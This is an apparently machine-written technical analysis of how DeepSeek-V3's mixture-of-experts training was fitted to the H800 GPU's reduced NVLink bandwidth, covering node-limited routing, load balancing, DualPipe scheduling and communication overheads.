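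Real services are usually slower than this limit for other reasons. Users' conversations are often long, and attention, the calculation in which the model looks back at earlier text, then takes most of the time. However, V3 can speed up output by guessing an additional token at each step. According to Zhao and colleagues, 80% to 90% of these guesses are right, which raises output speed by a factor of 1.8, so the limit of 67 applies more to steps than to tokens.

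### Inference with a dense model

The H800's slower NVLink matters for a dense model that fits in one node. Llama 3.1 405B, at one byte per weight, needs 405 GB of the node's 640 GB. A company can use tensor parallelism across the eight GPUs to answer users quickly. DeepSeek's engineers also mention that tensor parallelism can be useful in inference.

Inference has two phases, and the bandwidth cut affects them differently. In the first phase the model reads the user's prompt, many tokens at once, and computing speed is the main limit. Under the assumptions of the training example, 1,000 tokens take 204 ms of computing, plus 72 ms of NVLink traffic on the H800 or 32 ms on the H100. The H800 is therefore 17% slower. This penalty is larger than in training because a forward pass takes a third of the computing of a full training step but half of its tensor-parallel traffic.

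In the second phase the model writes its answer, and memory speed is the main limit. If the eight GPUs serve 32 users at once, each with 4,000 tokens of earlier text, each GPU reads about 59 GB of weights and stored results for every new token. This takes 17.6 ms at 3,350 GB/s. Traffic between the GPUs adds 2.3 ms on the H800 and 1.0 ms on the H100, which makes the H800 about 7% slower. With a single user, the difference is below 1%. These figures are also estimates, based on the assumption that the H800's memory is as fast as the H100's.

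### Reported slowdowns

There seems to be no published test of the same training job on H800s and H100s. The figures in circulation come mostly from press reports of May 2023, before Nvidia started shipping the H800 in large numbers. On 3 May, Reuters reported that the export rules were having "only minimal effects" on China's AI sector, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023).

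In the fuller account that Taipei Times (2023) printed, industry experts estimated that the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs. One of them was Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, an American start-up that helped companies train models efficiently. He expected a slowdown of 10% to 30% and thought better algorithms could get around it. By the relation above, his range means that exposed NVLink traffic takes 8% to 24% of an H100's time, which fits the worked example and the lower end of the measurements by Wang and colleagues.

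The claim about doubled costs is much weaker. The article's only support for it is an anonymous industry source, who said that a company using a hypothetical chip that takes twice as long would spend $20 million on training instead of $10 million. For an H800 to take twice as long as an H100, exposed NVLink traffic would have to fill 80% of the H100's time. In *Oases* (2023), tensor-parallel communication took 59% and 65% of the training time for two models on four consumer RTX 3090 GPUs, whose links are much slower than the H800's.

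The article also reports that Tencent expected its H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. Yicai Global's *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* makes clear that Tencent was comparing the new cluster with its own previous generation, so the figure doesn't measure how much the reduced bandwidth slows the H800. It does show why Chinese buyers wanted the chip, which was a large improvement on what they already had.

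TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* (2023) repeated a figure from the website MyDrivers that put the older A800's performance within 70% of the A100's. If this means that the A800 runs at 70% of the A100's speed, it is hard to believe as a general result. The two chips differ only in NVLink, which is a third slower on the A800, so the A100 would have to spend about 86% of its time on exposed NVLink traffic for the A800 to be that much slower. The number may come from a test of communication alone, or from the ratio of the bandwidths (400 to 600 GB/s, or 67%).

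For inference, Zuo and colleagues collected published throughput figures for DeepSeek-R1, a later model with the same architecture as V3. The H800 figures come from DeepSeek and the H100 figures from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

| Tokens per second per GPU | H800 (DeepSeek) | H100 (SGLang) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, test conditions | 7,839 | 7,417 |
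| Writing answers, test conditions | 2,325 | 2,172 |

The H800 comes out 6% and 7% ahead of the H100 despite its slower link. The comparison is not controlled, because the software differs, the H100 figure for reading prompts assumes a perfectly even load on the experts, and the figure for writing answers simulates guessing additional tokens. DeepSeek's live service was also slower on average than its tests, at 4,026 tokens per second for reading (not counting text it had already stored) and 1,850 for writing. The figures can't show that the H800 is as good as the H100, but any effect of the slower NVLink on this type of model was small enough for differences in software and settings to hide it.

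### Whether training suffers more than inference

The slower link hurts training somewhat more than inference, but the difference is smaller than the common description of the H800 as a chip that is bad at training suggests. For a dense model of 405 billion parameters, the estimated performance loss is about 12% for training and 7% or less for writing answers, though reading prompts loses more than either, at 17%. All three losses are far below the 56% that Nvidia cut from NVLink's speed, because the GPUs spend most of their time computing or reading their own memory.

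An inference provider can also avoid the loss from the slower link by running more copies of a model, or by splitting its layers across GPUs, which doesn't cause the idle time seen in a training pipeline. Individual users may still get their answers a little later.

For large MoE models, how much the slower link's effect differs between training and inference depends on how engineers route the traffic. DeepSeek's online service does not use NVLink for the exchange between experts. In training, its GPUs also used NVLink to pass token data to other GPUs in the same node, so DeepSeek had to design around the slower link.

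## How DeepSeek-V3 was fitted to the H800's links

V3 has 61 layers and represents each token as 7,168 numbers. The first three layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, from which the router picks eight for each token. In total, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or about 44 million in total. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts hold about 656 billion weights, nearly all of V3's parameters. Spreading V3 over a cluster therefore mostly means deciding where to put the experts and how to get tokens to them.

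DeepSeek deliberately uses small experts. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, explain that each expert can be split into several smaller ones, with each token using proportionally more of them. The computing per token stays the same, but the router has many more combinations to choose from. A router that picks two of 64 large experts has 2,016 possible pairs, while one that picks eight of 256 experts, each a quarter of the size, has about 410 trillion combinations. The shared expert learns what all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it. The disadvantage is more traffic, because a token may have to go to eight GPUs instead of two for the same amount of computing.

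### Sixteen stages of 64 GPUs

DeepSeek used 16-way pipeline parallelism, so each stage holds about four layers. Each stage runs on 64 GPUs in eight nodes, and each GPU holds four of a layer's 256 experts. One pipeline therefore takes 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs, half of the cluster.

DeepSeek also lists data parallelism but gives no number for it. It probably accounts for the remaining factor of two, with two groups of 1,024 GPUs. This is an inference from the multiplication, but it fits DeepSeek's statement that training on a trillion tokens took 3.7 days on all 2,048 GPUs.

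There must also be data parallelism within each group of 64 GPUs. Without tensor parallelism, each GPU needs the complete attention weights for its layers, so it can run attention on its own text independently. It depends on the other 63 only when its tokens go to experts on those GPUs.

This layout uses little memory for weights. A GPU holds about 14 or 15 routed experts across all its layers. Together they have about 640 million weights, which take up 2.6 GB at four bytes each. DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for overlapping communication with computation, needs a second copy of the weights, but both copies take up only about 5 GB of the GPU's 80 GB of memory.

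### Why DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism

Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. By a rough estimate, splitting the attention part of each layer across eight GPUs would have added NVLink traffic that took about 25% as long as the computing on an H800, compared with 11% on an H100. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, or 4.1 billion per layer, so at 500 trillion operations per second each of the eight GPUs would spend about 1 microsecond (µs) per token and layer on computing. The split would require one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, which together would take another 0.25 µs on an H800 or 0.11 µs on an H100.

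For the dense Llama 3.1 405B, twice as many all-reduces take about the same share of the H800's time as V3's would. Tensor parallelism suits V3 less well because V3 is narrower and does much less computing per token. The estimate also understates the share of time V3 would spend on all-reduces, because V3 does most of its matrix multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which shortens the computing but not these transfers. The all-reduces would also have competed for NVLink with the tokens on their way to experts.

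DeepSeek could avoid tensor parallelism in training only because the model fitted into memory without it. It credits several memory savings, such as recalculating some easily computed intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, and keeping a running average of the weights in the server's main memory. When serving users, DeepSeek uses tensor parallelism for attention, but only across four GPUs, to limit communication.

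### Node-limited routing

In a V3 pipeline, each stage fills eight whole nodes, so the traffic between stages crosses InfiniBand. With no tensor parallelism either, NVLink was largely free to help with the exchange between experts, in which InfiniBand is the slower link. DeepSeek's method, which it calls node-limited routing, works as follows:

1. DeepSeek divides the 256 experts of a layer into eight groups of 32 and puts each group on one node.
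2. The router scores all 256 experts for a token.
3. For each node, the router adds up the two highest scores among its 32 experts, and keeps the four nodes with the highest sums. It adds two scores because eight experts on four nodes make two per node.
4. The token gets the eight highest-scoring experts on those four nodes. They don't have to be two from each.
5. The token's GPU sends one copy to each chosen node over InfiniBand. The copy always goes to the GPU in the same position, for example from the third GPU in one node to the third GPU in another, because DeepSeek's network connects GPUs that way.
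6. The receiving GPU forwards the token over NVLink to the GPUs in its node that hold the chosen experts.
7. The results go back the same way. The experts' GPUs send them over NVLink to the GPU that received the token, which adds them up and returns a single sum over InfiniBand.

Systems commonly send one copy of a token to serve several experts in the same place. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) describes systems that send a token once to each GPU that holds any of its experts, so traffic depends mainly on the number of GPUs visited. DeepSeek applies the same idea to whole nodes and also limits how many nodes a token may visit.

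Suppose a token's eight best experts are on eight different nodes. The token takes up 7,168 bytes in the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses to send it to the experts. The table compares sending it to all eight nodes with sending it to four.

| For one token, outward trip | Eight nodes | Four nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sent over InfiniBand | 8 | 4 |
| InfiniBand time at 50 GB/s | 1.15 µs | 0.57 µs |
| InfiniBand time at 40 GB/s | 1.43 µs | 0.72 µs |
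| NVLink time to reach eight experts, at 160 GB/s | up to 0.36 µs | up to 0.36 µs |

Zhao and colleagues consider the lower InfiniBand speed the effective one, because small messages and delays waste part of the card's capacity. The NVLink speed is the one they achieved.

The comparison of eight sends with four comes from Zhao and colleagues and describes the extreme case, in which a token's eight experts are on eight different nodes. One of those nodes is the token's own, which needs no InfiniBand, so the true numbers are seven and, on average, 3.5, which is still a factor of two. A token's best experts are rarely spread that widely. If the router picked eight experts at random, they would be on 5.3 nodes on average. Sending one copy per node would then cut the copies from 8 to 5.3 even without the four-node limit, which would remove about another quarter.

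### Room for 13 experts

NVLink can forward about three copies of a token inside a node in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy to that node. DeepSeek divides NVLink's 160 GB/s by InfiniBand's 50 GB/s to get 3.2 experts per node, or 12.8 for four nodes, which it rounds up to 13. V3 could therefore use up to 13 routed experts per token instead of eight without lengthening the exchange.

DeepSeek's figure combines an achieved speed for NVLink with a nominal one for InfiniBand. With InfiniBand's effective speed of 40 GB/s, the ratio is 4 and the maximum is 16 experts. The additional experts would add no communication overhead, but five more per layer would add nearly 13 billion active parameters to V3's 37 billion, an increase of about a third, and computation would grow accordingly.

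The H800's NVLink was not the bottleneck in this exchange. With two experts per node on average, NVLink has to carry 100 GB/s to keep up with InfiniBand at full speed, and it can carry 160 GB/s. An H100's faster NVLink would not have delivered the tokens any sooner on average, though short bursts of traffic could still briefly fill the H800's NVLink.

### Keeping the experts evenly busy

An uneven load leaves most GPUs waiting for the busiest one. Routers also tend to develop favourites, and then the neglected experts learn little.

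Developers usually correct this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for distributing tokens unevenly among the experts, to the prediction error that training tries to reduce. This works, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text, because it also pushes the weights in directions unrelated to prediction. Wang and Kantarcioglu found that when the router's average scores are the same for all experts, the common formula gives the same penalty no matter how unevenly the tokens are distributed.

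V3 relies mainly on a method from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. Each expert has a number called a bias, and the router chooses the eight experts with the highest value of:

score + bias

After every batch, an expert's bias falls by a fixed step (0.001 in V3) if the expert received more tokens than average and rises by the same step if it received fewer. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.600 for some token and an underused one scores 0.595. After three batches their biases are −0.003 and +0.003, so their adjusted scores are 0.597 and 0.598, and the token goes to the underused expert. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the weight of an expert's output in the final sum still depends on its original score.

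The method uses counts from earlier batches because counts from the current text would reveal information about the tokens the model has to predict. For the last 500 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, DeepSeek set the step to zero, which froze the biases.

Wang, Gao and colleagues tested the method on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. With an auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer received 72% more tokens than average in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. With the bias, it received 4% more in both. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also fell slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

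DeepSeek repeated the comparison on models with 16 and 229 billion parameters. The bias method did better on nine of ten benchmarks for the smaller model and eight of ten for the larger. The larger model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2, while its score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 70.7 to 74.5.

The advantage seems to come from balancing over a whole batch, not from the bias itself. Common auxiliary losses balance the experts within each text, which makes it harder for an expert to specialise in a subject such as code. DeepSeek's engineers trained a 1-billion-parameter model with an auxiliary loss that balanced the whole batch, and it reached the same validation loss as with the bias (2.253, against 2.258 for balancing within each text). V3 keeps a very weak penalty for imbalance within each text, only to prevent extreme imbalance.

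The method also suits V3's layout. Speed depends on balance within each computing step, and each step in an MoE layer combines text from 64 GPUs. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that balance kept improving with their method as the amount of text per step grew, but levelled off with an auxiliary loss. Since every GPU holds four experts of each layer and every node holds 32, balancing the load on the experts also balances it across the GPUs and their links. DeepSeek says V3 never had to drop tokens, which some MoE systems do when an expert is full.

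Load that was balanced across experts in training can become uneven in use, because users' questions differ from the training text. DeepSeek's service therefore keeps extra copies of the busiest experts and regularly updates which ones it copies, for example every ten minutes.

### What the four-node limit may cost

The limit restricts each token to 128 of the 256 experts, which can exclude even the best one. For example, if a token's best expert scores 0.9 and the next best on that node scores 0.1, the node's sum is 1.0. If four other nodes each have two experts scoring 0.6 and 0.5, their sums are all 1.1, so the token is sent to those nodes and misses its best expert. Li (2026) writes in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that the limit on GPUs in V2, DeepSeek's previous model, likewise reduces traffic by narrowing the set of experts a token can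 use.

If a token's eight best experts were scattered at random, they would be on more than four nodes about 83% of the time, so the limit would usually change the selection. The loss in quality is probably much smaller than that suggests, because the eighth-best expert is often not much better than the ninth. The limit also applied throughout training, so the router and the experts could adapt to it, and experts that work well together may have developed on the same node.

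DeepSeek has published little evidence on how the four-node limit affects accuracy. Its V3 report includes tests that isolate the effects of its load balancing, 8-bit training and prediction of additional tokens, but none for the limit. Zhao and colleagues say they checked how the routing affects accuracy, first on small models and then briefly at large scale, but they give a result only for 8-bit training. V3 scored well on benchmarks with the limit in place, but those scores don't measure how much better it would have been without it.

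DeepSeek later removed the limit on the number of nodes and redesigned how it divides the model to keep training efficient, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This suggests that DeepSeek saw the limit as a concession to the hardware, though V4 also has less need for it. Experts in the larger V4 model do 6,144 operations for every byte they send or receive, compared with 4,096 for V3's experts by the same formula, so V4's GPUs have more computing to do while data are in transit. V4 kept the bias-based balancing.

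### What came from V2 and what from the H800

V3 inherited small experts, shared experts and a limit on each token's destinations from V2, which has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active per token. According to *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), V2 has two shared experts and 160 routed experts, of which each token uses six, and it limits each token to three expert groups. V3 applied the limit to nodes instead of GPUs, so that NVLink could deliver tokens to the right GPUs within each node. The bias method was new and replaced V2's auxiliary losses.

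Features that V3 inherited from V2 may have been responses to the H800, since V2 came out in May 2024, more than a year after Nvidia launched the chip. Asking which choices would also make sense on H100s is a better way to isolate the chip's influence.

Most of these design choices would also make sense on H100s. Small experts and load balancing don't depend on NVLink's speed. The four-node limit saves InfiniBand traffic, and InfiniBand is just as slow for H100s with the same network cards. Forwarding over NVLink would be even more attractive on H100s. If their NVLink also reached 80% of its nominal speed, it could forward about seven copies of each token that arrives over InfiniBand, enough for 28 experts per token on four nodes. So although Zhao and colleagues present the routing as a design for the H800, it mainly addresses the gap in speed between NVLink and InfiniBand, which Nvidia narrowed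 by slowing NVLink.

Avoiding tensor parallelism is the choice that follows most directly from the H800's slower NVLink, and the one that Zhao and colleagues attribute to it. But DeepSeek might have made the same choice on H100s. By the estimate above, tensor parallelism would have added NVLink traffic taking 11% as long as the computation on H100s, and a developer whose model fits into memory without it has little reason to accept that overhead.

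## Overlapping communication with computation

DeepSeek puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1 when V3's experts are spread across nodes. A GPU that computed and then exchanged tokens would therefore be idle about half the time.

DeepSeek doesn't explain how it arrived at the ratio, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. For each token and layer, a GPU sends about 25 KB over InfiniBand on the way to the experts and 50 KB on the way back, assuming 3.5 copies leave the node on average. If the backward pass sends the same amount, the total is 150 KB, which takes 3.0 µs at 50 GB/s and 3.8 µs at 40 GB/s. The computation takes about 4.1 µs if the GPU reaches half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. V3 does part of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, so the computation probably takes somewhat longer.

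Since InfiniBand is the bottleneck in this exchange, a cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have about the same ratio.

### Idle time in a pipeline

DeepSeek's solution, DualPipe, overlaps this communication with computation and shortens the pipeline bubble, the idle time at the start and end of each batch. It builds on two earlier ideas about bubbles.

The usual schedule for a pipeline is 1F1B, short for "one forward, one backward". Each stage runs a few microbatches forward to fill the pipeline and then alternates between one forward and one backward pass. This frees the memory for stored activations sooner than running all the forward passes first, but the bubble is just as long.

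In a 2024 Sea AI Lab paper, *Zero Bubble (Almost) Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues shortened the bubble by splitting the backward pass. For each layer, the backward pass computes the gradient for the layer's input and the gradient for its weights. The previous stage needs the input gradient before it can start its own backward pass, but the weight gradient is not needed until the weight update at the end of the batch. Standard software computes the two together, so the previous stage also has to wait for the weight gradient. Separating them lets a GPU send the input gradient immediately and compute weight gradients when it would otherwise be idle.

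Qi and colleagues tested this on dense models with 1.5 to 28.3 billion parameters, using up to 32 A100s. Their schedules processed up to 15% more text per second than 1F1B with similar memory, and up to 30% more when allowed more memory. But splitting the backward pass doesn't remove the wait in the middle of an MoE layer, where an expert can't start until its tokens arrive.

### Pairing a forward chunk with a backward chunk

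DeepSeek calls the work that a stage does on one microbatch in one direction a chunk. It divides each chunk into four parts:

1. Attention, which each GPU computes on its own text.
2. Dispatch, the all-to-all that sends tokens to their experts.
3. MLP, the computing inside the experts.
4. Combine, the all-to-all that returns the results.

The backward pass goes through these parts in reverse, and DeepSeek also splits its attention and MLP parts into input gradients and weight gradients, as Qi and colleagues did. Computing and communication alternate in both directions, so a GPU can run a forward chunk of one microbatch together with a backward chunk of another. While one of them computes, the other communicates. In simplified form, one layer looks like this:

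| Step | Forward chunk | Backward chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes attention | Sends gradients to the experts |
| 2 | Sends tokens to the experts | Computes gradients in the experts |
| 3 | Computes in the experts | Returns gradients from the experts |
| 4 | Returns results from the experts | Computes gradients for attention |

Ideally, the GPU is always computing and its links are always carrying data. In practice, the layers of the two chunks don't line up exactly and the parts differ in length, so DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the parts and adjusted by hand how much of the GPU handles communication. The traffic between pipeline stages also travels while the GPU computes. DeepSeek says both this traffic and the expert exchange can be fully overlapped with computation.

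A GPU could also overlap two forward chunks, or cut one microbatch into slices and overlap those. *Piper* (Frisella, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington paper on training software, explains why neither works as well as pairing a forward chunk with a backward one. Pairing two chunks in the same direction can add bubbles that outweigh the gain, and smaller slices make the GPU less efficient. In the steady state of a pipeline, every stage runs one forward chunk for each backward chunk, so a mixed pair fits the existing order.

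With a 1:1 ratio of computation to communication, V3 was close to the limit at which overlap can keep GPUs from waiting. If each token had needed twice the InfiniBand traffic, the GPUs would have waited for about half of it even with a perfect schedule. DeepSeek therefore also had to limit traffic, for example by sending each token to at most four nodes.

### Feeding the pipeline from both ends

The "dual" in DualPipe refers to the two directions in which microbatches travel, with half entering at each end of the pipeline. The GPUs at each end must therefore hold both the model's first and last layers. In V3, the GPUs that run stage 1 for one direction run stage 16 for the other, the next group runs stages 2 and 15, and so on. Work starts at both ends at once, so the longest wait for a first microbatch falls by about half, from 15 forward chunks at the last stage of a one-way pipeline to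 7 in the middle of a DualPipe pipeline.

This layout also saved DeepSeek some memory. V3 has a small extra module that learns to predict one additional token and shares two large tables with the main model, one belonging to the first layers and the other to the last. DualPipe puts both tables on the same GPUs, so the module can use them without another copy.

### How much idle time each schedule leaves

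DeepSeek compares DualPipe with 1F1B and with ZB1P, the schedule from Qi and colleagues that needs the same memory as 1F1B. Its formulas for the bubble use five quantities:

- p is the number of pipeline stages.
- F is the time for a forward chunk.
- B is the time for a whole backward chunk.
- W is the part of B that computes weight gradients.
- F&B is the time for a forward and a backward chunk that overlap.

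Qi and colleagues use B for the input-gradient part alone, so their formulas look different, but they give the same results.

This example uses V3's 16 stages and counts the computing time of a forward chunk as one unit. A backward pass takes about twice as much computing, roughly half of it for weight gradients, so W is 1. Without communication, F is 1, B is 2 and F&B is 3. At a 1:1 ratio of computation to communication, each microbatch needs 3 units of communication. If the two passes share it equally, F becomes 2.5 and B becomes 3.5, while F&B stays at 3 because all of its communication overlaps with computation.

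| Schedule | Bubble | Without communication | With communication at 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1) × (F + B) | 45 | 90 |
| ZB1P | (p − 1) × (F + B − 2W) | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 24.5 |

Without communication, DualPipe is only slightly better than ZB1P. DeepSeek says DualPipe significantly reduces bubbles compared with both 1F1B and ZB1P, but in this example nearly all of the improvement over 1F1B comes from splitting the backward pass. DualPipe is clearly better only when communication is heavy.

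Even then, the shorter bubble is the smaller benefit. V3's batches contained 15,360 texts of up to 4,096 tokens for most of the run. If the cluster held two copies of the pipeline, each GPU processed 120 texts per batch. DeepSeek's published test settings suggest that a GPU handled one text of 4,096 tokens at a time, which would make 120 microbatches. 1F1B would take 120 × 6 = 720 units plus the bubble of 90, or 810 in total, and ZB1P would take 780. DualPipe would take at least 120 × 3 + 24.5, or about 385, and a little more in practice because some chunks at the start and end of the batch have no partner to overlap with.

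On these assumptions, a GPU computes for 44% of the time with 1F1B and for up to 94% with DualPipe. Overlapping communication with computation saves up to 360 units, and shortening the bubble saves 65.5.

### The memory price, and a simpler version

DualPipe stores two copies of the weights. With p pipeline stages, it also raises peak activation memory from p to p + 1 chunks, an increase of about 6% for 16 stages. The second copy of the weights was practical for V3 because its expert weights take up only about 2.6 GB per GPU.

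The second copy of the weights turned out to be unnecessary. In *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, published on 27 February 2025 just as DeepSeek released its code, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the schedule consists of two mirrored halves. In a pipeline of eight GPUs, for example, the first and the last hold the same stages and do the same work at the same times. One can therefore remove half of the GPUs and send each microbatch through the rest twice, once for the first half of the layers and then in the opposite order for the second half. To use all eight GPUs, one splits the model into twice as many stages, each half as large. Every GPU then holds two small stages instead of two full ones, and no weights are duplicated.

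For 16 groups of GPUs, this version compares with DualPipe as follows:

| | DualPipe | Version without the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble in the 1:1 example | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Copies of the weights | 2 | 1 |
| Peak activations, in chunks | 17 | 16.5 |
| Traffic between pipeline stages | 1× | 2× |

The doubled traffic matters little for V3. A token's activations and gradients add about 29 KB per stage, compared with roughly 550 KB for the expert exchange in that stage's three or four layers, so doubling the 29 KB adds about 5% to the total.

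DeepSeek adopted the idea and published it as DualPipeV, after the V-shaped path of the microbatches. V3 had already finished training by then, and the change would have saved only about 3% of each GPU's memory. It saves more when a model's experts are spread over fewer GPUs, because each GPU then holds more weights. Qi and colleagues also showed that a model without expert parallelism doesn't need DualPipe's pairing, because doing the same work in a more flexible order removes the bubble entirely.

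### The code that moves the tokens

A GPU has to split its resources to compute and communicate at the same time. Network cards can read and write GPU memory directly, but V3's exchange also involves forwarding tokens over NVLink and adding up the experts' results. On the H800, the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) do this work as well as the model's arithmetic. They also move data in and out of the memory areas that the network cards use, arrange it for each expert, convert number formats and prepare the cards' instructions.

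DeepSeek wrote its own programs for the exchange and reserved 20 SMs for them, which it divided into 10 channels. If the channels are equal, each has two SMs. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps, and programs usually give every warp the same kind of work. DeepSeek instead gave different warps different jobs, depending on the GPU's place in a token's journey:

| Where the warps run | During dispatch | During combine |
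|---|---|---|
| The GPU that holds the token's text | Send the token over InfiniBand | Receive the sums over InfiniBand and add them up |
| The GPU where the token enters another node | Forward it from InfiniBand to NVLink | Add up the experts' results and forward the sum from NVLink to InfiniBand |
| The GPUs that hold the chosen experts | Receive it over NVLink | Send the results over NVLink |

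Every GPU sends its own tokens, forwards tokens for its neighbours and runs experts for others, all at the same time. The amount of work in each job changes with the routing, so the software adjusts the number of warps assigned to each. Where possible, the software also forwards each token as soon as it arrives, without waiting for later ones. InfiniBand and NVLink then work at the same time, and forwarding adds almost no time to the exchange.

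DeepSeek wrote parts of this code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, which sits below the CUDA language that most GPU programmers use. DeepSeek says it did this to reduce interference between communication and computing. All SMs share the GPU's L2 cache, a small, fast memory between the SMs and the main memory, so messages that pass through it can push out data that the other 112 SMs need for computing. Custom PTX instructions, together with automatic tuning of the size of each piece of data, greatly reduced the use of the cache and the disturbance to the other SMs. The PTX code let the GPU use both links at full speed while slowing the model's computing as little as possible, but it did not make the links faster.

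### What the reserved SMs cost

According to DeepSeek, the H800 has 132 SMs, so the 20 reserved ones make up 15% of the chip. Their tensor cores, which do the matrix multiplication, are almost unused. With 112 SMs left, the same computation takes up to 18% longer (132 ÷ 112 = 1.18). Across 2,048 GPUs, this is equivalent to losing about 310 GPUs.

This is an upper estimate. Zhao and colleagues write that "up to" 20 SMs work on communication, and DeepSeek adjusted the share by hand. Operations limited by memory speed also slow down less when fewer SMs are available for computation.

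Overlapping was still worthwhile despite the lost SMs. In the example, losing them lengthens an overlapped pair of chunks from 3 units to about 3.5, but without overlap the pair would take 6, so overlapping makes training about 1.7 times as fast. At that ratio, DeepSeek would have needed more than six days per trillion tokens without overlap, rather than 3.7.

DeepSeek could have avoided most of this 15% overhead by letting the network cards deliver each token directly to the GPUs that hold its experts, as it does in its online service. In training, this would have nearly doubled the traffic on InfiniBand, the slower network, because each node would receive a separate copy for almost every chosen expert. At a computation-to-communication ratio of 1:1, the GPU couldn't have fully overlapped that much traffic with its computing.

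There seems to be no published figure for how many SMs comparable H100 users reserve for communication. According to Lenovo, the H800 matches the H100 in everything except NVLink and 64-bit speed, so the H100 should also have 132 SMs. Training a model like V3 on H100s with the same network cards and routing would require forwarding the same tokens. DeepSeek says 20 SMs are enough to fill the H800's NVLink and InfiniBand links. An H100 would have more NVLink bandwidth, but its InfiniBand cards would deliver tokens no faster, so it would probably need a similar number of SMs. If so, most of the 15% of SMs that DeepSeek reserves is due to spreading experts over many nodes, not to the export rule.

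DeepSeek treats the loss as a general fault of current hardware. It asked chipmakers for a separate processor to handle these messages and an interface that would let programs use NVLink and InfiniBand as one network. Zhao and colleagues went further and suggested network adapters that can forward data to a particular GPU within a node without using SMs.

The balance is different when the model generates answers for users, because each expert handles few tokens at a time and memory reads limit speed more than arithmetic does. DeepSeek wrote in its V3 report that it was exploring an overlap in which one microbatch runs attention while another goes through dispatch, experts and combine. Since the experts need little computation in this case, they could share a small group of SMs with dispatch and combine, leaving the rest for attention.

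### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek published much of this software during its "open source week" in February 2025. *DualPipe Explained* (Zhang, 2025) lists DeepEP, the library for exchanging tokens between experts, and three releases from the fourth day: DualPipe; EPLB, a tool for balancing the load on experts; and profile-data, a set of performance measurements. It does not list HAI-LLM, the framework in which DeepSeek trained V3.

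DeepEP contains two kinds of programs. One forwards tokens over NVLink and suits training and reading prompts. The other sends everything through the network cards and suits writing answers, where a short delay matters most. Users can set how many SMs the forwarding programs occupy. According to DeepSeek's notes on the library, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the company tested the forwarding programs on H800s with V3's training settings. DeepSeek also cautions that the code may differ slightly from what the V3 report describes.

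A later version of DeepEP seems to need fewer SMs. HubLens' *DeepEP*, a third-party summary, describes a significant reduction from earlier versions but gives no number. If the reduction is large, the 15% of SMs that V3 gave up was partly due to immature software.

### Independent measurements

Frisella and colleagues provide the most useful outside test. They trained MoE versions of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on up to 32 A100s in four nodes and compared DualPipeV with older schedules, in the same software except in the last row of the table:

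| Model and software | Compared with | Gain from DualPipeV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, Piper | 1F1B | 13% |
| 1 billion parameters, TorchTitan | 1F1B | 3% |
| 9 billion parameters, Piper | Interleaved 1F1B | 10% |
| 9 billion parameters, Piper | Interleaved 1F1B in Megatron | 6% |

Interleaved 1F1B gives each GPU several smaller stages instead of one, which shortens the pipeline bubble. It was already 5% faster than plain 1F1B in Piper, so it accounts for part of the 13% gain, and the overlap itself added about 8% for the smaller model.

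These gains are far below the factor of 1.7 in the V3 example, but each expert group in these experiments had only four GPUs, compared with V3's 64, so there was probably much less communication to overlap with computation. If the GPUs had spent about 9% of their time waiting for messages, eliminating that wait would produce a gain of about 10%. The results show that the method works outside DeepSeek and on a chip with different links, but they give little indication of how much V3 gained from it.

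The experiments also show that the gain depends on implementation details. TorchTitan, a training framework for the PyTorch programming library, also has a DualPipeV schedule but gained only 3% from it. University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026), the team's own summary of the work, attributes the difference to TorchTitan's use of separate threads for the forward and backward chunks, which accidentally made the GPU do some of the work in sequence.

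The team also found that different kinds of traffic can interfere with each other. When the GPUs summed gradients in the background, the expert exchange took 1.46 times as long, because both used the same network. V3's GPUs also had to sum gradients for their copies of the attention weights. DeepSeek claims full overlap for the expert exchange and the traffic between pipeline stages, but gives no figure for this interference.

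Engineers at the American AI company Nous Research had a different problem when they added DeepEP to TorchTitan. Their *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* reports that DeepEP's programs for exchanges within a node slowed down badly as they spread the experts over more GPUs. One of the first things they tried was changing the number of SMs reserved for DeepEP.

Nobody seems to have published a test of DualPipe at V3's scale, with 64 GPUs per expert group on H800s. The evidence that the overlap was nearly complete in the real training run comes from DeepSeek's report and the performance measurements the company released.

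## Sending fewer bytes and adding links outside the chip

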